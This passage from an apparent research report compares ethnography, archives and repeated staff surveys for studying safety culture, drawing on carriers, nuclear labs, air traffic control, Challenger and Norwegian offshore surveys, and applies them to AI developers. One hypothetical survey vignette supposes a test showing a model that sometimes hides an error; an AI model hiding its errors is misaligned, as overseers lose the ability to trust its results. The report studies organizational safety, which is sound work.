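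While aircraft land on a carrier, people in many parts of the ship talk constantly over several radio channels. The researchers understood little of this at first. With experience, they realized that seasoned sailors barely followed the content but listened for anything that departed from the usual pattern, and reacted to it almost instantly. As many as a dozen people might be monitoring the settings of the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft. Sailors would have struggled to describe this habit of listening in an interview, and the manuals didn't cover it. Much of the knowledge of how the ship's tasks fitted together was not written down.

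Because they were there, the researchers also saw a problem that was missing from the formal results. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training before deployment, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. The ship passed, partly because the referees adjusted their evaluation. But the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment had gone up, and that officers and crew were unhappy with how they had performed. Anyone who read only the evaluation would have concluded that the shorter training was enough.

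The safety figures had a similar gap. By April 1987, the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings of the arresting gear, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. But the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time. A rise in those errors would have been the earliest sign of decline, and it would have been preserved only in sailors' memories.

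Paul Schulman, another member of the Berkeley group, studied Diablo Canyon, Pacific Gas & Electric's nuclear plant in California. In a 1993 article, he described departments that constantly negotiated over written procedures and revised them, even though nuclear operators have a reputation for following procedures to the letter. He argued that this made the plant more reliable. A researcher who saw only the finished procedures would have missed the negotiation.

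### A weapons laboratory, from outside the fence

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had much less access. He was an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco when he debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The scientist impressed him so much that three years later, in 1987, he moved to Livermore to study the people who worked there, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. Most of their work was secret, so for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he relied on interviews instead of taking part in the work, as Yee's (1998) review of the book points out.

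Gusterson did not need the laboratory's permission to live in the town. He told the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that he spent two years living in three houses with people who worked at the lab. (MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) gives his stay as two and a half years.) He went to various churches on Sundays and joined the lab's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams.

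He had expected to meet conservatives who feared communism. Many of the scientists turned out to be liberals, some of whom had protested against the Vietnam War, and about three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. One told him that working on conventional weapons would be immoral. This scientist was comfortable designing nuclear weapons because he was convinced that nobody would ever use them.

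That conviction was widespread at the lab and resembles an underlying assumption in Schein's sense. It settled the moral question for most designers, who no longer saw a conflict. A safety questionnaire would probably have missed it.

Gusterson (1996) made the laboratory's secrecy part of his study. In *Working with Secrets*, an excerpt from the book, he observes that the laboratory applied its secrecy rules unevenly and that scientists differed widely in how they interpreted them. Secrecy also affected families, and wives described themselves as "science widows" in the weeks before a nuclear test, when their husbands worked up to eighty hours a week on something they could not discuss at home.

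But he could not watch designers argue over an odd result, or see who gave way when a test date was close. His method was good at showing what people believed about their work but weaker at showing what they did when it went wrong, which is a serious limitation for a study of safety culture.

He did learn how a community passes on its skills, and what happens when it has to stop. Young designers had traditionally worked as apprentices until they got a nuclear test of their own. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and the laboratories turned to simulations. According to MIT News, the debate over a permanent test ban split Livermore by generation. Older scientists still thought the only way to test a bomb was to explode it, while younger ones thought simulations could replace some explosive tests.

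Fieldwork of this kind can also put people at risk. Gusterson later interviewed nuclear weapons scientists in Russia, and he admits in *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists* that he had not thought through the dangers to them or to himself. Off-site interviews free the researcher from the employer's control, but the employer can still punish the people who talk.

### Small events at nuclear plants

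Constance Perin got closer to the work by asking about particular events. Her book *Shouldering Risks* is based mainly on interviews with some sixty experts about four events at three American nuclear plants. It also draws on her earlier field studies at eleven plants in the United States and abroad. The events were minor compared with the industry's disasters, and included an automatic reactor shutdown, a security lapse and a near-miss with a transformer.

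Perin found that the nuclear industry analyzed events using ideas about control that engineers had developed for designing and building reactors. These ideas fit event analysis poorly because designing a reactor means specifying parts and procedures in advance, while understanding an event depends on working out what an ambiguous signal means. A review team that looks for a broken part or a missed step may produce a list of repairs without asking why experienced people read the same signal differently.

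Small events are practical to study because they happen often, the participants are usually still at the plant, and no catastrophe has affected how people remember them. Researchers can also compare what people say with the official account in the plant's own review. However, interviewers don't see the event as it happens, and they arrive after people have already agreed on some kind of story.

### Air traffic control over two decades

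Diane Vaughan had spent most of her career studying how organizations go wrong, and then wanted to study what she called a "negative case", a risky system where people caught early warning signs and corrected them. She told Au (2022), in *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning*, that she first saw inside air traffic control in 1998, when she signed up for a tour of a radar facility in New Hampshire and was the only person who turned up.

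Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) outlines Vaughan's study of air traffic control. She began fieldwork at four New England facilities in 2000, intending to write an article or two, and left in June 2001. On September 11, three of the four handled the hijacked planes that hit the World Trade Center. She went back to study the effects of that day, and returned again in 2017, after the authorities had automated much of the system. Her book *Dead Reckoning* (2021) combines the fieldwork with about forty years of the system's history.

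Both watching and asking were important because the controllers' general answers differed from their stories. When Vaughan asked whether the work was risky, they said it wasn't, as long as you followed the rules. When she asked about a mistake they had learned from, they recalled every detail, often years later, including the planes in the sky and the feeling that their heart had stopped. A survey would probably have included only the question about risk.

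Departures can shape what a researcher hears. One interviewee told the researcher that the people who found the job stressful and risky "left a long time ago". The controllers who remained were sincere, but they were also the ones who could tolerate the work. Interviews with current staff therefore have the same weakness as panel surveys, which lose the people who resign.

The 2017 visit revealed a change that would have been hard to notice from outside. At some of the radar facilities, six to eight controllers used to sit elbow to elbow in a small, dark room, where they could overhear each other. To save money and modernize, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) merged facilities into large, bright control rooms, a change compared to moving "from a shoebox to an airplane hangar". Controllers could no longer hear their neighbours, and people from different facilities clashed because each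 group had its own way of doing the job. The controllers themselves had to rebuild a shared way of working.

Vaughan also thinks that newer controllers had lost some of the older ones' skill. The FAA had hired almost nobody between 1992 and 2004, and later sped up training to fill the gaps. Planes now flew mostly along automated routes, but when a plane left its route, neither the pilots nor the new controllers could handle it well. This loss might not show up in accident figures for years, but Vaughan could see it because she knew what the older controllers had been able to do.

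She told Au that she could sit beside the controllers for a long time and still not be able to do their job without the training. But she needed to visit often enough, and at different hours, to see how much the work varied.

### Reconstructing the Challenger decision

Vaughan's best-known study involved no fieldwork of this sort. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings, which held back hot gas in the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had failed in unusually cold weather. Vaughan began studying how NASA had come to accept the risk only after the decisions had been made.

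After the accident, a presidential commission gathered NASA's internal documents and interviewed the people involved, and its material went to the National Archives in Washington. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, the collection she used contained 160 commission interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA records. She also conducted her own interviews. Without the accident, an outside sociologist would have had little chance of seeing most of this material.

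Vaughan started from the idea that managers had broken rules. She gave it up after studying the records, because the decisions that looked like misconduct afterwards had been normal to insiders at the time. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), opens with the night before the launch and returns to it after several chapters on the preceding years, when the reader knows what the participants took for granted.

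Her chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) summarizes how the risk came to seem acceptable. The process repeated a cycle of four steps:

1. **Anomaly.** On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring. The design did not permit any erosion.
2. **Reinterpretation.** Engineers inspected the damage and calculated a safety margin. The result suggested that the seal could tolerate even more damage than they had found.
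3. **Acceptance.** On that basis, managers and engineers judged the risk acceptable. The flight readiness review, a formal set of meetings at four levels of the organization, endorsed the judgement, and the shuttle flew again.
4. **New baseline.** The accepted damage became a precedent. When erosion recurred, people could compare it with what had already flown safely, instead of with a design that allowed none.

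Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and the pattern of evidence made it easier. Signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage might follow a damaged one, which suggested that a fix had worked. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to happen again. Others became routine, and people took their regularity to mean the machine was behaving as expected. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also describes repeated fixes that seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

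NASA was also short of money and behind schedule, and Vaughan argues that this produced a "culture of production", in which deadlines and efficiency came to seem part of good engineering. Schedule pressure alone doesn't explain the O-ring decisions, because NASA did stop flights to repair problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The pressure mattered when the evidence was ambiguous, because the schedule left no time for a thorough study of a problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

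Another part of her explanation is structural secrecy, which means that an organization's structure can keep people from understanding a danger even when nobody conceals it. Senior officials relied on the project groups for engineering analysis, and those groups had already concluded that the erosion was acceptable and passed that conclusion up the hierarchy. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited too rarely to question anything the engineers did not already consider serious.

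On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three locations held a teleconference that was the last chance to stop it. Nobody had told NASA's safety representatives about the call. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching in the cold. The engineers would normally have had to show that a launch was safe, but this time managers wanted proof that it was unsafe, and the engineers did not have enough data to provide it.

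Like the notes from the ATLAS experiment, many of these records date from before anyone knew the outcome. But Vaughan's later work shows a weakness of relying on archives. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return and killed its crew of seven. Foam had struck shuttles since the first flight in 1981. Since the design stage, NASA had expected damage to the heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them, so it treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The foam problem left no trail of memos like the one worried engineers had written about the O-rings before Challenger. People write less about a danger the more completely they accept it, so archives may contain the least evidence of the assumptions people hold most strongly.

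Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident and largely wrote its report's chapter on NASA's history. She found striking similarities between Columbia and Challenger, but Columbia isn't an independent test of her theory because she helped write the official explanation.

### A good record under scrutiny

The political scientist Scott Sagan used archives to study a case where no disaster had happened. By the time he published *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the United States had kept nuclear weapons on alert for decades without an accidental nuclear war or nuclear explosion. This looked like a success for high reliability, and so a difficult case for Perrow's theory. Sagan searched declassified military files and interviewed former officers to find out how close the system had come to failing.

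One of his cases took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and the pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

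The man in the car who stopped the planes was not one of the safeguards that the designers had planned, and after the next error there might have been nobody in the right place. Defenders of the system can say that somebody did stop the planes, but a near-miss is better evidence of a reliable organization when the check that worked was one the organization had deliberately put in place.

Sagan also argued that military commands had reasons to describe such incidents as proof that their safeguards worked, and so learned less from them than they could have. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) credits him with showing how political pressure and bureaucratic interests can shape the behaviour of units within a larger institution.

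An ethnographer at Volk Field would almost certainly have missed that night, and on almost any other night would have seen disciplined crews at work. Archives are better for finding rare failures across many sites, and fieldwork for learning how ordinary work is done. Neither method shows how often serious near-misses occur unless somebody recorded them.

### Studying successes and studying failures

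The Berkeley group drew heavy criticism for choosing organizations that seemed to succeed. A study of successful organizations can describe what they have in common, but can't show which of those features made them safe, because failing organizations may have the same ones. Access adds to the problem, because an organization that is proud of its record has more reason to admit researchers than one that is struggling. Rochlin and colleagues, writing in the Navy's own journal, concluded that carriers needed experienced staff and enough time at sea. That may well be right, but it would also help a navy argue against budget cuts.

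The group also saw only part of each ship. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the field, notes that the original studies covered units that did not necessarily represent the whole organization. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's many tasks, which also include navigation and supply. The Enterprise, for example, ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego while its flight deck was setting records. Rochlin and colleagues mention the accident in a note and suggest that a difficult combined exercise may have contributed.

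Comparing the carriers with NASA before Challenger shows what a study of successes alone would miss.

| Feature | Carrier flight operations | NASA before Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Pride in getting the job done | A "can-do" organization that is reluctant to say it isn't ready | A "can-do" attitude that drew resources away from safety |
| Layers of checking | Up to a dozen people monitor the arresting gear | Four levels of flight readiness review |
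| Stopping the operation | The lowest-ranked sailor on deck can do it without penalty for a mistake | On the last evening, doubtful engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe |
| What checkers rely on | They hear the same reports directly, at the same time | They depend on the project groups' analysis |

Both organizations had a can-do attitude and several layers of checks, so neither feature can explain by itself why one seemed so much safer. The organizations differed in who could stop the work and whether the people checking it had information of their own. These differences are worth studying elsewhere, but a comparison of two organizations that differ in so many other ways can't establish a cause.

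The Berkeley researchers have a reasonable reply to part of the criticism. If such organizations must fail often, even one that doesn't needs explaining, so studying a few successes is enough to raise the question. The researchers also recorded differences within their successful cases. The ship with the shortened training was riskier than it would otherwise have been, and a carrier fresh from the shipyard could not yet do tasks that were routine on older ships. Such comparisons within one organization over time depend much less on how the researchers chose the organization.

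High reliability may also be less durable than a study of a few good years suggests. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), describes how an American submarine, the Greeneville, hit a Japanese fishing boat. Two crew members whose jobs required them to question the commanding officer's actions did not do so. The newsletter describes the vessel as going from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". Alternatively, the crew's willingness to speak up may have been weak for a long time but untested until then.

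Studies of accidents have the opposite bias. Suppose fifty engineering teams each accept a small anomaly, and one of them later has a disaster. A researcher who starts from the disaster will find that the team had normalized a problem, but will learn nothing about the 49 teams that did the same and came to no harm. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX because the records were unusually full, and they acknowledge that the cases show how processes of drift operate, "not how often they end in failure". They add that organizations that have not had an accident withhold such records.

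Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Vaughan tried to counter this by reading the shuttle records in the order people wrote them and noting what else needed attention at the time. Anomalies appeared on many parts of the shuttle on every mission, so O-ring damage did not stand out then as it does now. Her evidence about the cracked fuel duct also helps, because it shows that the same organization stopped for one problem and continued despite another.

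Vaughan's study of air traffic control was meant to supply the missing comparison but does so only partly, because she chose it on the grounds that controllers got things "mostly right", which again selects a case by its success. Her return in 2017 is more convincing, because she could compare the same kind of work before and after a change whose outcome she had not known when she began. Another way to address the selection problem is to search a good record for hidden failures, as Sagan did. A third is to study small events, as Perin did, and this is probably the easiest for a researcher to repeat.

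### What carries over to AI developers

Aircraft carriers, like AI developers, have constant staff turnover. Nearly the whole crew changed about every forty months, and half the officers left each year. Rochlin and colleagues identified three ways know-how survived. Long-serving chief petty officers moved between similar ships and trained the newcomers. Many officers had already served on another carrier. And the Navy replaced people continually instead of all at once, so most of the crew always knew the ship.

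A researcher at an AI developer could look for equivalents, such as a few engineers who have worked on many launches and whom everyone consults when a test result looks odd. If they leave within a few months of each other, the company may lose habits that no document records. People who move between AI developers might also carry practices with them, as naval officers do, but those officers stay within one navy, with common ranks and training, while AI developers are competitors with secrets to protect. A developer that doubles in size faces a harder problem than a carrier that replaces its crew, because the newcomers soon outnumber the people who could teach them.

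The parallel is weaker for settled procedures. A carrier crew in 1987 was repeating a task that the US Navy had refined over decades, and Barkett and colleagues note that NASA also drifted within mature procedures, while the leading AI laboratories are young organizations. A closer match might be the Soviet Navy, which was fitting out its first large carrier in 1987. The Berkeley group expected it to need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and to lose lives during that training.

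Vaughan could identify the first deviation because the design allowed no O-ring erosion. A developer whose standards are still forming may have no agreed standard from which to measure a departure. A later section discusses how to tell eroding standards from learning in such cases. Ethnographers can at least record what people expect before each test. If a team writes down in March which result would worry it, and gets that result in May, the researcher can see whether the team delays the launch or changes its mind about what is worrying.

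Danger is also harder to see in an AI model than on a flight deck. A badly set arresting cable can send an aircraft into the sea in seconds, and NASA's engineers could examine a damaged O-ring after a flight. A model may have a dangerous ability that nobody tested for, or may cause harm months later and far from the company. An observer on a carrier can watch people respond to a hazard that everyone recognizes, but an observer at an AI developer will often see people argue over whether there is a hazard at all, which is closer to what Perin studied at nuclear plants.

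Livermore may be the closest precedent for an AI developer. Its scientists were highly trained, worked in secrecy on a technology that outsiders feared, and were convinced that the worst would not happen. Gusterson's method is also the one that a researcher can use without a company's consent (see the section on access to AI developers). The researcher would live near the staff, join their clubs and interview them about their lives as well as their work. This could show what people at a developer believe about the technology and whether those beliefs change as models become more capable, but not what happens in the meeting where someone decides whether to release a model.

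Vaughan's return to air traffic control suggests when to observe AI engineers who, like the newer controllers, get less practice as AI agents take over more of the routine work. An ethnographer who watched these engineers only on ordinary days might see an efficient team with little to do. The ethnographer would learn more on days when an agent stops or behaves strangely, and a person who has rarely done the job by hand has to decide what to do next.

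## Asking staff the same questions year after year

A questionnaire can reach a whole company within a week, while an ethnographer can watch only a few people at a time. A researcher can also send the same questionnaire a year later and compare the answers. The answers measure safety climate but reveal little about assumptions that staff no longer notice. Other industries have run such surveys for more than forty years, so researchers have a good deal of evidence on what they detect and how their results can be misleading.

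### What climate questionnaires measure and predict

The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first influential safety climate questionnaire in 1980. It had 40 items, and he tested it in 20 industrial organizations in Israel. Workers in the same company largely agreed, so Zohar could treat their average score as a feature of the company. Companies with higher scores also tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. Workers' views of their managers' attitude to safety were one of the two themes that mattered most.

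Most later questionnaires work in the same way. Respondents mark how far they agree with statements such as "My manager would rather finish late than skip a check", often on a scale from 1 to 5. The researcher averages the statements on one theme into an index, then averages the index over a team or company. Averaging over a group makes sense only if its members broadly agree. A team in which half the members answer 1 and half answer 5 has the same average as a team in which everyone answers 3, but it has no shared climate. Researchers call the degree of agreement climate strength, and *The influence of organizational tenure on safety climate strength* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) examines how it relates to length of service. At a fast-growing AI developer, where many people are new, a researcher should report the spread of answers as well as the average.

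In the usual theory, safety climate affects accidents through staff behavior. Staff see how managers react when someone stops work or cuts a corner, and they act accordingly. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) combined many earlier studies and found that the link also runs the other way. Past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries, presumably because people who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's safety. So if a single survey finds low scores at sites with many accidents, it can't show which came first. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period.

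In a 2006 study, Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin surveyed staff at an Australian hospital twice about the safety climate in their work group, their motivation to work safely and their own behaviour, and compared the answers with five years of accident records. In groups with a better climate at the first survey, members' motivation tended to improve afterwards. More motivated people later reported safer behaviour, and groups whose behaviour improved went on to have fewer accidents. The study supports the theory better than a single survey could because it shows the order in which the changes happened. But it covers one hospital, and staff rated their own behaviour. In a later review of the field, Griffin and Curcuruto report that pooled studies also link the organizational context to people's motivation to work safely.

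The evidence for climate surveys is much weaker for rare accidents than for the minor ones that hospitals can count regularly. An AI developer's worst accidents would be rare, and some may be of a kind that has never happened. Most offshore petroleum companies in Australia use staff surveys, but *Human Factors* (2020), an information paper from the country's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, warns that the scores do not measure safety culture or reliably predict major accidents. NOPSEMA accepts them only as part of a broader analysis.

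### Norway's survey of offshore workers

Norway's petroleum industry went through major restructuring in the late 1990s, and people in the industry were unsure how this had affected safety. The authorities responded with the Risk Level Project (RNNP in Norwegian). Its annual reports combine staff opinion with records of injuries, near-misses, maintenance and the condition of safety barriers (Vinnem, 2025, *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas*).

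The survey has taken place every other year since 2001. In the thirteenth wave, from 13 October to 23 November 2025, 6,349 people replied, or 25.7 per cent of the workforce as estimated from working hours, according to Havtil (2026), Norway's offshore safety regulator. The survey goes to whoever is offshore during those weeks, so it is a repeated cross-section, not a panel. It includes 39 statements about the health, safety and environment climate, and also covers working conditions, sleep, illness and how often people fear particular accidents.

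The 2025 answers were mostly the same as in 2023 or better. Havtil's summary gives the number of climate statements with significantly better ratings as 14, 13 and 6 in different places, so the exact figure is uncertain. Only one statement received worse ratings: "Risk-filled operations are always carefully planned before they are started". When researchers test 39 statements at the usual 5 per cent level, about one will appear to worsen by chance. The result is therefore a reason to look at how companies plan dangerous work, but not enough to show that planning has deteriorated.

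Most of the improvement came from mobile facilities, such as drilling rigs. Workers there rated 13 statements better than in 2023, compared with three on production facilities. They also made up a larger share of respondents than before. The respondents have aged too, with the share aged 41 to 50 falling from 30 per cent in 2011 to 18.6 per cent in 2025 while the share aged 51 and over grew. Havtil considers the mix of respondents stable enough to compare one wave with the next, which is reasonable for two years. Over fourteen years, a researcher would want to compare people of the same age in the same kind of job.

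The answers about maintenance show why RNNP doesn't rely on the survey alone. In 2025, over 40 per cent of workers believed that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe, according to a Havtil press release. This was the worst-rated climate statement. Its rating had improved since 2023 on both kinds of facility, which an analyst with only the survey would have reported as progress, but the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Companies had also increased the hours they spent on maintenance in both years, so workers may have seen more repairs without knowing how much work was waiting.

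### A good survey before a blowout

The best-known case against climate surveys comes from the same industry. Antonsen (2009), in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a 2003 staff survey on Snorre A, a platform in the Norwegian North Sea, with two investigations into a gas blowout there in November 2004. The survey results were favourable, but the investigators described serious failures at every stage of the work.

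The blowout began in a damaged well that the operator, Statoil, wanted to reuse. According to *Blowout on Snorre A*, Lindberg's account for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, the tubing acted like a piston as the crew pulled it out of the well, and sucked up gas. The gas escaped around the outside of the well and rose from the seabed beneath the platform until the sea seemed to boil. At 19.42 the crew measured gas at 60 per cent of the concentration at which a spark can cause an explosion. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people aboard, and by half past one in the morning only 35 remained.

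The crew needed power to pump heavy mud into the well, so the platform manager restarted the main generators, even though this could have ignited the gas. Supply ships couldn't approach, so the crew mixed their own mud, and the next morning they used almost the last of it to bring the pressure down to zero. The Petroleum Safety Authority, Norway's regulator at the time, called the incident one of the most serious on the Norwegian continental shelf and concluded that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident.

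Its investigators found 28 breaches of the regulations. People had failed to follow governing documents, assessed risks poorly and broken the requirements for barriers in the well, and managers had not been involved enough. The survey missed these problems partly because 21 of the 28 breaches occurred on land, while Statoil was planning the job. Someone working on the platform could describe daily life accurately without knowing how planners had assessed a particular well.

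Workers also answer by the standards they are used to. Snorre A's chief safety delegate, Anders Lothe, said all three of the platform's owners had driven it very hard, "like a supercharged car", with too little maintenance. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, similarly argue that safety-critical work had become caught up in a culture of optimizing business performance. When everyone works at that pace, a survey statement such as "we have enough time to work safely" may seem true.

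The gap of about a year between the survey and the blowout is a weaker explanation. Strauch (2015) cites Antonsen's description of culture as "conservative", meaning slow to change. If so, most of what the investigators found in late 2004 should already have existed in 2003. The earliest of the 28 breaches also dated from more than a year before the blowout.

Defenders of surveys can reply that the investigators knew about the blowout and went looking for failures, and might have found a dozen breaches on any platform. Antonsen's comparison also covers only one platform, so it doesn't show how many others had good survey results and no blowout. The survey may also have been right about the crew, since the investigators praised the commitment of those who stayed and said it was crucial in preventing a bigger accident. The safest conclusion is that good answers from one group are weak evidence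 of how another group makes decisions. At an AI developer, a survey of the engineers who test models would not show how executives choose a launch date. The planning statement that worsened in RNNP's 2025 survey deserves attention because most of the breaches at Snorre A occurred in planning.

Two later studies also compared surveys or ratings with other evidence. In one, *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) compared an assessment of a Dutch air force squadron with an investigation of an incident there. A "ladder" ranks organizations on steps from careless to exemplary, and they found that a higher rung went with worse outcomes. Because this is again a single unit, it can show that a good rating doesn't guarantee safety, but not that good ratings generally precede accidents.

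The other study, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012), covers Norway's national rail administration. In 2009, the country's rail regulator told the administration to improve its safety culture as a condition of its three-year authorization. Consultants from Det Norske Veritas assessed the organization in 2010 and again in 2011. The questionnaires and interviews produced different results, and Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough. Nobody was trying to explain an accident, so hindsight can't account for the difference.

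### When the average falls but nobody changes their mind

Even a survey that measures climate well is subject to the composition effect, in which hiring and departures alone change the average. Suppose that 140 of a developer's 200 staff, or 70 per cent, support the norm that launches wait for safety tests. A year later, 150 of the 200 remain, and 70 per cent of them still support the norm. The developer has also hired 250 people, of whom 50 per cent support it. The company average has fallen to 57.5 per cent, or 230 of 400 people.

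The drop still matters for the company's decisions. If the company picks five people at random to decide on a launch, the chance that at least three of them hold the norm falls from 84 to 64 per cent. But a manager who lectured the veterans in response would be addressing the wrong group.

The average can mislead in other ways too. In each row of this table, 70 per cent of the 200 staff hold the norm in year 1, 50 people leave, and 250 join.

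| What happens | Those who stay, year 1 | The same people, year 2 | Newcomers | Company average, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind, and leavers are typical | 70% | 70% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Nobody changes their mind, but everyone who leaves held the norm | 60% | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Veterans lose the norm, but newcomers are more cautious | 70% | 60% | 76% | 70% |

In the last row, one in seven of the veterans who held the norm has given it up, but the company average hasn't changed. A researcher could discover this by asking respondents when they joined, a question that is easy to add and doesn't identify anyone in a large company.

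It isn't enough in the second row, where 50 people who all held the norm have left. Support among the 150 who stayed was 60 per cent in both years. But the researcher would find 70 per cent support among all staff in year 1 and 60 per cent among veterans in year 2, and would probably conclude that some veterans had changed their minds. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to link each person's answers across the two years. Asking people the same questions as they leave would also show whether the company is losing the staff who care most about the norm.

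### When the same words come to mean something else

Linked answers still can't be compared if people have begun to understand the question differently. Health researchers call this response shift. A patient with a worsening chronic illness may rate their quality of life the same as two years earlier because they have adjusted their idea of a good day. Robert Golembiewski and colleagues made a similar point about organizations in 1976. They distinguished real changes in conditions from changes in how people use the scale and changes in what people think the concept means.

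Take the statement "I look into odd test results before moving on". In year 1, an engineer might spend two days reading a model's raw outputs. By year 3, an AI agent might investigate the result while the engineer spends five minutes reading its summary. The engineer can honestly mark 4 out of 5 both times, even though the practice has changed almost completely.

Changes in how staff interpret a question are a particular problem for anyone who suspects normalization of deviance. If a team gradually comes to accept shorter tests, its members will also use those tests as the standard for what counts as "thorough". A team that has fully accepted the lower standard may give the same scores as one that never lowered it. Scores are more likely to fall while the change is under way and some people still object to it.

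Researchers can reduce the problem by asking questions that leave less room for interpretation, such as how many hours the respondent spent on the last odd result. They can also ask everyone to judge the same short story each year. The story might be that a test shows a model sometimes hides an error, the team can't reproduce the result in two days, and the launch goes ahead on time. If respondents called this "careless" in year 1 and call it "acceptable" in year 3, their standard has changed. A third method is to ask people in year 3 to rate year 1 by their present standard and compare this with the rating they gave at the time. However, people may misremember year 1 or assume that things must have improved.

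Survey researchers also have a statistical check, called measurement invariance. They assume that several answers reflect one underlying opinion, so that each answer is roughly *a* + *b* × climate + error. Here *b* is how strongly the answer depends on climate, and *a* is the answer's starting level. The check has three steps:

1. The same statements should belong together in every wave. If "I can raise concerns" used to go with trust in managers and now goes with satisfaction with software, the index has changed its meaning.
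2. Each statement should have the same *b* in every wave, so that a one-point difference in climate has the same effect on the answers.
3. Each statement should also have the same *a*. Only then can researchers compare the averages of two waves.

Suppose a developer introduces a one-click tool for reporting anomalies. Agreement with "I report anything unusual" rises from 3.5 to 4.0, while the four other statements in the index stay level. The value of *a* for that statement has changed, probably because reporting became easier, and the researcher should not count the rise as a better climate. But the check works by comparing statements with each other. If people lower their standards for all five by the same amount, the questionnaire will still pass despite this response shift.

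Changes to the questionnaire cause similar trouble. In 2025, the RNNP researchers began asking only people who said they had an emergency role whether they were well trained for emergency tasks. Since those people get the training, the answers may well improve even if the training is the same. The new version makes sense, because the old one asked people about tasks they didn't have. But to compare 2025 with earlier years, a researcher would have to exclude people without an emergency role from the earlier answers too.

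### How many people a survey needs

Small companies and teams have another difficulty, which is that answers vary by chance. A researcher wants to be fairly sure of noticing if support for a norm falls from 70 to 60 per cent. The usual convention is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall (the "power"), with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For two independent samples, the number of people needed in each is approximately

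*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The terms in the middle measure how much yes-or-no answers vary. The size of the fall is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many people.

A safety team of 40 is far too small for this. With 40 respondents in each wave, the researcher would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall only if support dropped from 70 to about 40 per cent. People who worked with the team would probably notice a change that large without a survey. If all 40 members answer both times, however, they are the whole team, so a fall from 28 supporters to 24 can't be due to sampling. The researcher still wouldn't know whether four people had really changed their minds or merely answered differently on the day.

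A panel helps because it compares people with themselves, so only those who switch answers add noise. If 12 per cent of people abandon the norm and 2 per cent adopt it, support falls by the same ten points, but a panel needs only about 108 people to detect it. If 15 per cent abandon it and 5 per cent adopt it, the fall is still ten points, but the panel needs about 155 people. Clear questions therefore reduce the number of respondents needed, because fewer people switch answers at random.

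Even a panel can't settle the matter statistically for the team of 40. Suppose five people abandon the norm and one adopts it. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The smallest change that would pass the 5 per cent test is six people all switching in the same direction. But the researcher knows that six people answered differently, and can offer the whole team interviews about what has changed. For a small team, these interviews would be more useful than another wave of the survey.

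Linking answers requires staff to trust that nobody will use their answers against them. People can make up a response code from private details, such as the first letters of two relatives' names, so that researchers can link their answers without knowing their names, although some will forget their codes. Small teams need more protection. RNNP reports separately on a facility only if it receives more than 25 replies, according to Havtil's *RNNP Spørreskjemakartleggingen 2025* (2025), a leaflet for respondents. By that rule, at least 26 of the 40 people on the safety team would have to answer before anyone could see the team's results.

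Panels also shrink quickly. If a quarter of a developer's 400 staff reply each year, and replying one year makes no difference to replying the next, only about 25 people will answer two years running. A low response rate makes the averages less certain than the sample size suggests. Suppose that 70 per cent of those who reply hold the norm, but three-quarters of the staff don't reply. Support across the company could be anything from under 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but at a company where staff disagree about safety, whether people reply may well depend on their opinions.

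### What AI developers' staff have been asked

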